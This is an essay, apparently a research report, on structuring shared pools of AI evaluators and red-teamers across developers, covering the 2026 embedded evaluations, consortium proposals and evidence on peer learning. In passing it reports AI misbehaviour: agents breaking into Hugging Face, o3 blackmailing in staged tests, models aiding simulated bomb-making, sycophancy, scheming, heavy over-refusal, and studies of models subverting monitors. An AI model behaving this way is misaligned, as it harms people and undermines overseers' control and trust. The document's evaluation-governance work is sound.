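# Shared pools of evaluators and red-teamers for AI developers: how to structure and govern them

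## What a shared pool is and who evaluates whom today

A shared pool of evaluators is a group of expert testers whose time is available to several AI developers under common rules. The developers are the pool's members, and the people and organisations that do the testing are its evaluators. Developers can lend one another staff or use outside organisations that serve several developers at once (common evaluators). A pool administrator collects the fees, assigns the evaluators and enforces the rules. At the end of 2026, no AI developer appears to belong to a formal pool, but a few evaluators already work for companies that compete with each other, and Anthropic and OpenAI have just begun to bring evaluators into their own offices.

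### Evaluation, red-teaming and the pool

An evaluation is a test of a model, or of a developer's safety practices, that ends in a report. Evaluators usually put questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the model can do, others look for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's procedures. In June 2026, for example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). A finding is any flaw or conclusion that an evaluator documents.

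Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find flaws before others do. The term comes from military war games by way of cybersecurity, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To test whether a model refuses to write malware, a red-teamer might ask for it twenty times in different words, then wrap the request in a story. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Even if every attempt fails, someone with other skills might have succeeded, so the results depend a good deal on who is on the team.

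Suppose three developers form a pool by jointly retaining five virologists who also know how to test AI models. One developer books two of the virologists for three weeks before a release, and another books the same two the following month. If these virologists discover that a popular quiz on laboratory work omits the step where amateurs usually fail, the pool's administrator tells all three developers.

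The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three reasons developers bring in outsiders: confirmation (checking whether the developer's own tests and conclusions hold up), robustness (testing the model with methods the outsider chooses) and supplementation (providing skills or staff the developer lacks). A developer can reasonably direct supplementation, but confirmation and robustness testing lose much of their value if the developer directs them. An administrator who fills all three roles from one pool must therefore decide, for each assignment, whether the evaluator is there to assist the developer or to assess its work.

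### Why developers might share

Good evaluators need an unusual mix of skills. The Frontier Model Forum says that someone who re-runs a developer's tests needs technical knowledge of AI systems, enough statistics to handle noisy results, and expertise in the risk itself, such as biology for biological weapons or computer security for hacking. Some subjects also require a security clearance, because a tester cannot tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously correct without knowing the correct answer, which may be classified. The Forum considers outside assessors particularly useful in classified areas, since developers may lack both the data and the expertise.

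Few people meet all of these requirements. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the AI companies during their careers, which reduces the number who can claim to be independent.

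Each developer also needs these people only some of the time. Testing is concentrated before releases, and the Forum lists extra capacity in these periods as one use of outside assessors. The unit for counting that capacity is the expert-week, one week of one qualified evaluator's work. If a developer releases three models a year and needs a biology specialist for four weeks each time, the specialist is busy for 12 weeks and free for 40. Four such developers would fill 48 weeks of the same person's year if their testing periods never overlapped. Rivals who time their launches against each other will often want the same specialist in the same fortnight, which reduces the benefit of sharing.

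The investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests how scarce expert time can be. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to find out what had happened. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had six days on site, which is at most 18 working days between them, or less than four expert-weeks. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

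A lack of experts does not explain all of this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model Astra before its release, and got four. More biologists would not have given it more time. NPR, which reported the case, compared it with AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted and under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. If he is right, a pool will give evaluators more time only if its members also commit to a minimum testing period, and developers have little reason to accept one while their rivals do not.

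### Time that runs out and findings that do not

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. An expert's time is rival because once a virologist has spent a week on one company's model, no other member of the pool can have that week. An administrator therefore can't allocate more expert-weeks than the pool contains. Findings are non-rival, since ten developers can all act on the same report without using it up.

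Much of the case for a pool rests on this difference. Suppose a study takes *c* expert-weeks and is worth *v* expert-weeks to each of *n* developers. A developer will commission the study alone only if *v* is greater than *c*, but the study is worth doing for the group whenever *n* × *v* is greater than *c*. If the study takes six expert-weeks and is worth four to each of three developers, none of them will commission it alone, even though together they would get twelve expert-weeks' worth of benefit from it.

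This calculation holds only for findings that apply to more than one developer. Security evaluators often set models "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system, and the Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to check whether these exercises measure real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. If a reviewer shows that an exercise measures only puzzle-solving, the result holds for every developer that uses that exercise. A quirk in one company's training run may be of no use to other developers, and a pool that found only such quirks would do little more than schedule reviewers' time. Even a widely applicable finding takes some work to use, since each developer must still check whether the flaw affects its own model and then fix it.

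A shared pool might become what economists call a club good. Members can share a club good, such as a swimming pool, with little loss to one another until it gets crowded, and they can exclude anyone who hasn't paid. James Buchanan, who published his theory of club goods in 1965, asked how many members a club should admit, since each new member covers part of the cost but adds to the crowding.

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is one that users deplete and that is hard to close to newcomers. Each user has a reason to take more than is good for the group, unless the users agree on limits and enforce them.

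Findings that circulate only among paying members are a club good. A pool can ration expert time by fee or by rule, but when several developers rely on the same few experts and nobody manages the queue, that time starts to resemble a common-pool resource such as a fishery. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators can refuse work.

### Two meanings of "strong members raise weak ones"

One hope for a shared pool is that strong members will help weak ones improve. This could happen in two different ways. Skilled evaluators could help less skilled ones, as when a newcomer works beside a veteran red-teamer for a month and picks up their methods. Or capable developers could help less capable ones, as when a company with good safeguards shares its methods or findings with a company that has poor ones.

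Improvement among a pool's evaluators doesn't imply improvement among developers, or vice versa. Every junior tester in the pool might improve while the weakest developer keeps releasing models after three days of testing. A weak developer might also copy a rival's safeguard from a report without any of its employees learning how to test. We can therefore infer little about developers from research on how people learn from able colleagues, or about evaluators from research on how firms learn from other firms.

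### Who evaluates whom at the end of 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic acted first. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it named METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is due to take on model evaluations and adversarial testing, but that arrangement was still being prepared in October.

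OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their makers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), or about 100 expert-weeks if all six work full time. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project by Transluce, which will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

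According to passages of OpenAI's post quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and the two have a preliminary agreement on a separate test of the monitors. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation than to a check on OpenAI.

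Set side by side, the publicly known relationships overlap in two places.

| Evaluator | At Anthropic | At OpenAI | At other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Six embedded staff; earlier reviews of risk reports | Two assessments planned; test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | Pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon; access and computing credit from xAI |
| SecureBio | Review of a risk-report chapter | Biology test of Astra before release | |
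| Faculty (Accenture) | Evaluations and adversarial testing, in preparation | | |
| Apollo Research | | Six embedded staff for four months | |
| Goodfire | | Analysis of models during training | |
| Transluce | | Six-week review of alignment tests | |

The entries for METR at other developers come from METR's own list of partners. Two governments also run evaluators of their own. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both.

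### A small pool without common rules

METR evaluates models for both of the developers that have gone furthest in admitting outsiders, and it has had some dealings with most of their large American rivals. SecureBio serves the same two developers on a smaller scale. In effect, a small shared pool already exists, and developers need it at the same time. In the autumn of 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, placed its six staff at Anthropic, and prepared its assessments at OpenAI. It also worked through about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data for a study of how fast the company is improving its models, which Scripps News covered in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

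This pool has no common set of rules. Neither an administrator nor price decides which developer gets METR's next available expert-week, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Each developer negotiates access and publication separately, and Mother Jones complains that OpenAI has set different terms for each of its four assessors. Findings do not pass freely between developers either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. The developers share the evaluators' scarce time but keep back any findings METR does not publish, though these would take almost no effort to share.

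A shared evaluator can also spread its own mistakes. Misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three developers would probably not have had the same trouble if each had hired a different tester.

The closest thing to shared rules comes from the evaluators. AEF-1 is essentially a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. It relies on disclosure, so SecureBio could report that it had four days but could not insist on 20. The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the standard, went further in an open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 signatories called on all frontier developers to embed several independent organisations each. OpenAI told NPR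 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that its pilots should help to establish them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is the only commitment that binds several developers at once, though only morally. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) and Nvidia signed it. Among other things, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (as quoted by NPR) to assess their safety practices.

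Under that wording, one evaluator is enough, and the company can choose an accountancy firm or a research laboratory. The wording doesn't specify how long testing must last, how much access the evaluator gets, or whether the evaluator may also work for a competitor. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's employee-like access. OpenAI mentioned it in support of four narrower pilots. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that these pilots satisfy the Accord, even though they fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. If the Accord is read that loosely, a developer could probably also keep its pledge by joining a shared pool. No law requires more. NPR notes that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

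The other signatories have been slower. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to posts by Elon Musk and by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as examples of company leaders calling for embedded evaluators. As of late November, no public reports showed that Google, Meta or xAI had named any. Much testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari wrote that month in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and Google DeepMind relies on automated tests and its own specialist red-teamers. Unannounced agreements may exist, since METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the post describing the test.

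## Choosing the form of the pool

Developers can share evaluators in four ways: by testing each other's models or lending each other staff, by using a common evaluator, by letting testers compete in an open exercise, or by leaving the testing to a public institute. They differ mainly in who employs the evaluators, which affects how much a developer will show them and how freely they can criticise the developer.

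| Form | Who employs the experts | Who sets the tests | Who sees the results first | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing or lent staff | The developers | The developer that does the testing, or the host of lent staff | The two developers | Rivals fear exposure, and the tests suit the tester's own models |
| Common evaluator | An independent organisation | The evaluator, within the access it can negotiate | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator depends on developers for access, and its mistakes affect several of them |
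| Open exercise | Nobody; participants enrol as individuals | The organiser | The organiser | The tasks are too mild to cover the worst risks |
| Public institute | A government | The institute | The institute and the developer | The institute lacks staff or comes under political pressure |

### Developers testing each other

Anthropic and OpenAI tried mutual testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its in-house tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models (OpenAI, 2025).

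Each company worked through the other's public API, the interface that outside programmers use, and both relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model. This let the testers see more of what the model itself would do, because when a filter blocks a request, they might learn only that the filter works. The results don't measure how often ChatGPT or the Claude app would do the same.

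Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that held thousands of long conversations with the models in invented situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users make drugs or bombs or plan attacks, usually after a simple request. Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In staged scenarios that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

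OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a system's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In tests for false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

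Both companies warned against exact comparisons of these results, some of which reflect the testing software as well as the models. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and the software passed instructions for using tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. This almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software did not support that model, and it could not use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI replayed attacks that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI's models, so Claude may have weaknesses that those attacks miss. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

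OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run. The weaknesses that Anthropic reported mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, but OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues were less enthusiastic about repeating the exercise. They wrote that it took a lot of organising, expected such work to remain a small part of their testing, and thought that publishing test materials for everyone would scale better. Publication would save expert time, but developers could then train their models to pass the published tests.

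The exercise could not have delayed a release, because all the models were already available. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. A pool meant to inform release decisions needs access to unreleased models, and developers will be far less willing to give a competitor that access.

The two companies seem to have failed to agree on a binding version of the exchange. They came close, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the data. Rai wrote as if talks were continuing. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, citing a summary of the reporting, wrote that the companies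 reached the contract stage and then gave up for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is second-hand, but it fits The Information's wording better.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A rival could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation), and a rival's written warning could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, called the potential liability "enormous". These may be real obstacles, but nobody has reported that they ended the talks. A warning from METR would also leave a written record, and both companies have invited METR in. Liability therefore can't fully explain why developers would accept independent evaluators but not each other. A better explanation is that they fear showing a competitor their models' weaknesses.

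Lending staff would make that fear worse, because a lent evaluator would work with the host's internal systems and then return to a competitor. Nuclear operators send staff to review each other's plants, but no AI developer is publicly known to have lent its evaluators to a rival.

### A common evaluator or a consortium

A shared evaluator has no competing model to sell, so developers can give it more access than they would give a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had only OpenAI's public API to work with. ITPro reports that the four outside assessors OpenAI has since named can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from different points in its training, depending on the project. They can also question the engineers who did the work.

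The most detailed plan for a common body, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), predates these assessments. It proposed an organisation of developers and evaluators that would coordinate testing and advise governments. The case for outside testers was already familiar, and the paper cites Brundage and colleagues (2020) on the risk that internal audits are less objective and rigorous.

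They argued that evaluators who work separately waste effort. Half of them might study deception while nobody studies whether AI concentrates power. An evaluator who discovers a flaw in a testing method has no easy way to tell the others, except through personal contacts or academic papers. They still wanted some repetition, because in such a young science a second team needs to check the first team's results.

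They also feared a race to the bottom. If a developer needs approval from an accredited evaluator and can choose which one, lenient evaluators will attract more customers. An evaluator who loses business by finding problems will search less thoroughly and interpret unclear results in the developer's favour. As reports of problems become rarer, there seems to be less reason to spend money looking for them, and evaluators get worse at finding them.

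Under one version of the proposal, the consortium would assign evaluators to the most capable new models and fix the price. It would certify evaluators for particular risks, such as biology or hacking, and issue only a few certificates for each. Evaluators would then compete to impress a panel of experts with no conflicts of interest, rather than to please developers. The best evaluators would concentrate on new frontier models, and commercial testing firms could use established methods on less capable ones. The proposal also discusses hiding evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators could write harsh reports without losing future work, but it expresses doubt that this could succeed in a field where so many people know each other.

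Certification requires someone to tell good evaluations from bad ones. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. A panel could still check an evaluator's independence and record-keeping, but it would have less basis for judging whether the tests measure the right thing.

The proposal leaves much of the governance open. Members with conflicts of interest could belong without helping to make decisions or write standards. The pool could also follow the model of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where a committee of the main funders and states sets the budget and broad aims while researchers control much of the daily work. CERN's member states pay in proportion to their GDP but have one vote each. Some large contributors have tried to use their money to gain influence, mostly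 without success.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also list ways a consortium could fail. Developers or evaluators could turn it into a lobby, or it could issue standards that nobody enforces. Some members might join only to learn from the others. Research consortia in other fields have collapsed after losing one member they relied on heavily.

Nobody has built this consortium, but parts of the diagnosis still hold. Findings still don't pass freely between developers. The race to the bottom is harder to see, since METR charges nothing for its evaluations. But METR needs access, and a developer can punish a harsh evaluator by withholding access as well as fees.

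A common evaluator could also help developers pause at the same time. Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. When an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability in one developer's model, the participating developers pause training, evaluation or deployment of that model and any others that may have the same capability.

A mutual auditor, meaning one evaluator that tests every participant's models, could run a scheme in which developers pause when their models show a dangerous ability. Suppose the auditor finds that one developer's model can hack into power stations. It then tests the other two participants' models and finds the same ability in one of them. The two affected developers pause, the third carries on, and none has to show its model to a rival. If each developer tested only its own models, one that found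 the problem would have an incentive to keep quiet, since a pause would cost it money and might let competitors catch up.

The auditor would need a contract that obliges developers to act on its findings. Its mistakes would also do more harm, because a false alarm could stop several companies at once. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since a lawsuit already accuses four developers of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

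Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a more modest body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is reportedly modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

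In September the planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. If it only certifies auditors, and developers still choose among them, it will resemble the 2023 plan without the part meant to stop developers from shopping around. 李 also reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is on a list of possible scientific advisers, some of whom had not yet been approached. Appointing her would add useful expertise but also put the head of a leading evaluator inside the body that certifies evaluators.

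### Open exercises

In an open exercise, the organiser invites many people to attack the same systems and scores their attempts. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised with public bodies in late 2024.

The first was part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They worked online during September and October and tested three language models in three settings. Their task was to get harmful dietary advice from a meal planner, mistakes or nonsensical itineraries from a travel assistant, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

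The organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a cybersecurity conference on 24–26 October. Four companies had applied to have their models or applications tested. The red-teamers worked in two groups, attacked office software in six categories of risk, and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide to red-teaming.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held the third exercise, partly online and partly in person. Participants looked for bias in language models across nine countries and languages. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the exercise supplied data for new benchmarks, and partner institutes developed a testing method that other countries could adopt.

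The paper doesn't report how many flaws the participants found, their success rate or how they compared with professional red-teamers. It concludes that open exercises produce meaningful results and can be scaled up, but several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence and one works for the Singaporean agency, so they are assessing their own projects. The paper does show that organisers can recruit hundreds of people and select a small group for harder work. The 30 top scorers were about one in 15 of those who enrolled. A pool that is short of evaluators could use an open exercise to find candidates, even if it doesn't use the results for anything else.

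Tasks in an open exercise have to be safe to give to strangers. An organiser can ask 457 members of the public to extract film spoilers, but could not responsibly ask them to extract instructions for making a pathogen from an unreleased model with its filters off. Open exercises are better suited to harms that ordinary users recognise, such as an insult that a native speaker may notice but a specialist in another country would miss. They can also help companies that build products on other developers' models, since many of these companies have no red team.

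### Public institutes

A public institute doesn't need developers' fees, and it can employ people with the security clearances that some subjects require. A developer can work with institutes in two countries, as OpenAI does with CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain. The institutes can share the preparation and divide the subjects if they test a model together, while testing it separately takes more expert time but lets them check each other's results.

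Institutes can also reduce the technical problems seen in the 2025 exchange, in which Anthropic and OpenAI had each built their testing software mainly for their own models. After testing Claude, OpenAI concluded that standard testing software would make future exchanges easier, and it named CAISI and AISI among the organisations that could be particularly valuable here. An institute that regularly tests models from several companies has good reason to build software that works with all of them.

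The main weakness of a government-run pool may be a shortage of staff. CAISI already does some testing before release, but 李 reports that some of the people planning SAFA doubt it has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that a body that depends on public money may be forced into decisions by a government's threat to cut its funding, and that one with a mission to advance national interests will struggle to win cooperation from abroad.

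International inspection by public bodies has precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits its member countries' aviation systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, including some in hardened facilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the nuclear example in response to developers who consider their models too novel or sensitive for outsiders to test. The example suggests that secrecy alone need not rule out inspection. But both agencies work under treaties, whereas CAISI and AISI test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements.

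### A choice for three developers

Suppose three developers of unequal size want more outside testing. The large one employs 40 evaluators and needs 48 expert-weeks of outside testing a year. The medium one employs ten and needs 24, and the small one employs one and needs 12.

If they choose mutual testing and every evaluator spends two weeks a year on other members' models, the large developer contributes 80 expert-weeks, the medium one 20 and the small one two. The two smaller developers need only 36 between them, so the large developer's contribution is more than enough. The large developer can get at most 22 from the other two, less than half of what it needs, even though its models are probably the most capable and therefore the most important to test.

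These three developers would do better with a common evaluator. They need 84 expert-weeks in total, about a year's work for two people, though covering biology, security and alignment would take more than two. They could begin with a small trial, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest for the consortium. The large and medium developers could also exchange test materials at little cost, and the small one could enter an open exercise if it makes a consumer product.

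Mutual testing becomes more attractive if the large developer will let outsiders use only its public API, because a common evaluator would then see little more than a rival would. It is also more attractive if no independent evaluator is free before the next release. Anthropic and OpenAI completed their tests of each other's models in June and early July 2025, so the large and medium developers could probably organise something similar at fairly short notice.

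A public institute should take over any tests that need classified knowledge, whatever the developers arrange for the rest. It might also be the better choice for the other tests if the pool would depend heavily on the large developer's money. If members pay by use, the large developer will cover four-sevenths of the cost, and the pool may not survive if that developer leaves. An institute with a secure budget and enough evaluators would avoid that risk. If the government can't promise both, the developers could keep the common evaluator and require the large developer to give a year's notice, so that the others have time to replace its share.

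## Whether expert evaluators raise less skilled ones

Any pool will contain both veterans and beginners, and its administrator has to decide whether to have them work together. A veteran may teach a beginner something that the beginner remembers after they stop working together. The beginner may also try harder for a while because a respected colleague is watching. And two people can sometimes do a task better together than either would alone, even if neither learns anything.

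An expert makes a beginner a better evaluator on the next assignment only by teaching them. Experts can apparently teach less skilled colleagues a good deal in a few weeks if someone organises the conversations, but working near an expert does little. The evidence comes from sales agents, cashiers, golfers and other workers, not AI evaluators.

### Organised teaching at a call centre

*Workplace Knowledge Flows*, by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, reports a 2017 experiment with 653 agents who sold television, phone and internet packages. The company's system assigned calls at random, so revenue per call was a fair measure of skill. Agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 70% more per call than agents at the 25th.

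Every agent got a randomly chosen partner for four weeks, and the researchers divided the agents into four groups according to their manager. In the meetings group, partners filled in a worksheet about their own week, including their worst call and how they could have handled it better. They then interviewed each other, wrote down the advice they received, and had a free lunch together. In the prize group, a pair could win rewards worth about $50 a person if its joint revenue rose more than two other pairs' did. A third group had both the meetings and the prizes. The control group had partners and a published joint score, but no meetings or prizes.

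Revenue per call rose by about 24% in the meetings group and by 13–14% in the prize group. When the four weeks ended, the prize group fell back to the control group's level. The meetings group stayed more than 17% ahead over the next 20 weeks, and the version published in 2020 gives its average gain as more than 15%. People probably learned something in the meetings, whereas the prizes only made them work harder for a month. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference.

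During the experiment, agents in the meetings group gained an additional 15% if their partner had above-median sales. The weakest agents improved the most. Strong agents improved only when their partner was also strong, but they lost nothing by helping a weak one. Of the 390 pieces of advice agents wrote down, 72% contained specific techniques, such as when to ask about the customer's credit during a call. Many of the others were encouragement, such as "stay positive".

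The agents could have asked for this advice earlier. In a survey, 93% could name three of the best sellers in their division, and the average agent expected talking to one of them to raise sales by 12%, but many were too intimidated to ask. If an administrator tells beginners that they are welcome to approach the veterans, probably few beginners will.

Partners made little difference without the meetings. The control group's sales changed no more than those of 83 agents in a distant office who had no partners and didn't know about the experiment. Professional golf provides similar evidence. The PGA Tour puts players of roughly similar standing into random groups of three for the first two rounds of most tournaments, so a player can watch how a better one deals with the wind or a sloping green. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, found no sign that better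 partners improved anyone's score. They could rule out a gain of more than 0.043 strokes for each stroke by which the partners were better.

Professional golfers have no reason to explain their methods to a competitor, and all of them are experts. Guryan and colleagues' 2007 working paper suggests that large prizes may outweigh social influences, that easily influenced people may not reach the top, or that professionals may learn to ignore the players around them. A pool's veterans probably resemble golfers in these ways more than its beginners do.

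Beginners also seem to benefit most at a Japanese company whose staff all work remotely. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* (2026) links experienced teammates to about 26% more clients for the newest quarter of staff and 9% more for the next quarter, with no clear effect on the rest. Each estimate comes from fewer than 200 observations, and the company did not assign teammates as part of an experiment. Still, the result is encouraging for a pool whose evaluators live in different cities.

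The biggest obstacle to copying the call centre is experts' lack of spare time. The call centre's agents spent about half their working hours off the phone, so the strong ones could help others without losing sales. If a pool books a virologist for 48 weeks of the year, she has no such gaps and can teach only by testing less. The more fully a pool books its experts, the more testing it will have to give up for teaching.

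### Working under a colleague's eye

Supermarket cashiers work faster when a fast colleague joins their shift, but they don't seem to learn from them. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) used two years of scanner records to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second, and compared changes in that rate over ten-minute periods as coworkers came and went. When the average productivity of the other cashiers was 10% higher, a cashier's effort rose by 1.7%. The sample covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009).

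The checkout layout let Mas and Moretti find out why. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see a fast colleague who couldn't see them. If they had been learning by watching, the opposite would have happened. The effect was also stronger between people who often shared shifts. The version published in 2009 likewise attributes the effect to social pressure. Slow cashiers accounted for most of the gain, and fast ones did not slow down. Even so, Mas and Moretti calculated that the best mix of workers on each shift would raise the chain's productivity by only 0.2%.

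Pressure from neighbours can have larger effects. Staff at another call centre took 7% more calls when people sat at both desks next to them, according to Smith School of Business' *How Peer Pressure Does the Manager's Dirty Work*. But only some of an evaluator's tasks, such as re-running a fixed set of questions, are as routine as answering calls or scanning groceries.

Guryan and colleagues' review of earlier research gives reasons to expect peer pressure to help less with harder work. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the presence of others improves performance on well-practised tasks and worsens it on complex ones. In a 1924 study, people in a group wrote more refutations of an argument than people working alone, but the refutations were worse. Similarly, a nervous beginner could report every odd answer from a model to impress the veteran at the next desk. Pressure can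 also make strong workers less productive. Fast fruit pickers who were paid by the amount they picked slowed down beside slower friends, even though they earned less as a result.

### Searching for flaws and grading them

Some of the benefit of working together may come from how a team combines its members' work. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that switched over three years from paying individuals by the piece to paying teams by the piece. Teams raised productivity by 14% on average, but the plant changed how people were paid and how they worked at the same time, so the gain could reflect teaching, pressure or a better division of labour. The earliest teams gained most, and the benefit shrank as more workers joined. A pool that begins with enthusiastic volunteers might also see its early gains shrink as it grows.

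The effect of a weak partner on an evaluator depends on the task. In a search for flaws, the best find counts, so a beginner who finds nothing doesn't reduce the value of a veteran's discovery.

Suppose a veteran has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw in a week and a beginner has a 10% chance. If they search independently, both will fail 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so the pair has a 64% chance of finding it. If the veteran spends so much time helping the beginner that her own chance drops to 50%, the pair's chance is 55%, which is lower than her 60% chance working alone. The pair does better than she would alone only if her own chance stays above about 56%. Checking the beginner's false alarms also takes time from her search.

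This calculation holds only if the two evaluators try different things. A beginner who copies the veteran's methods will tend to miss the same flaws, so the pair's chance will be closer to 60% than to 64%. Teaching can therefore make a search less effective. The pool can reduce this effect by letting beginners try their own ideas before they hear the veteran's.

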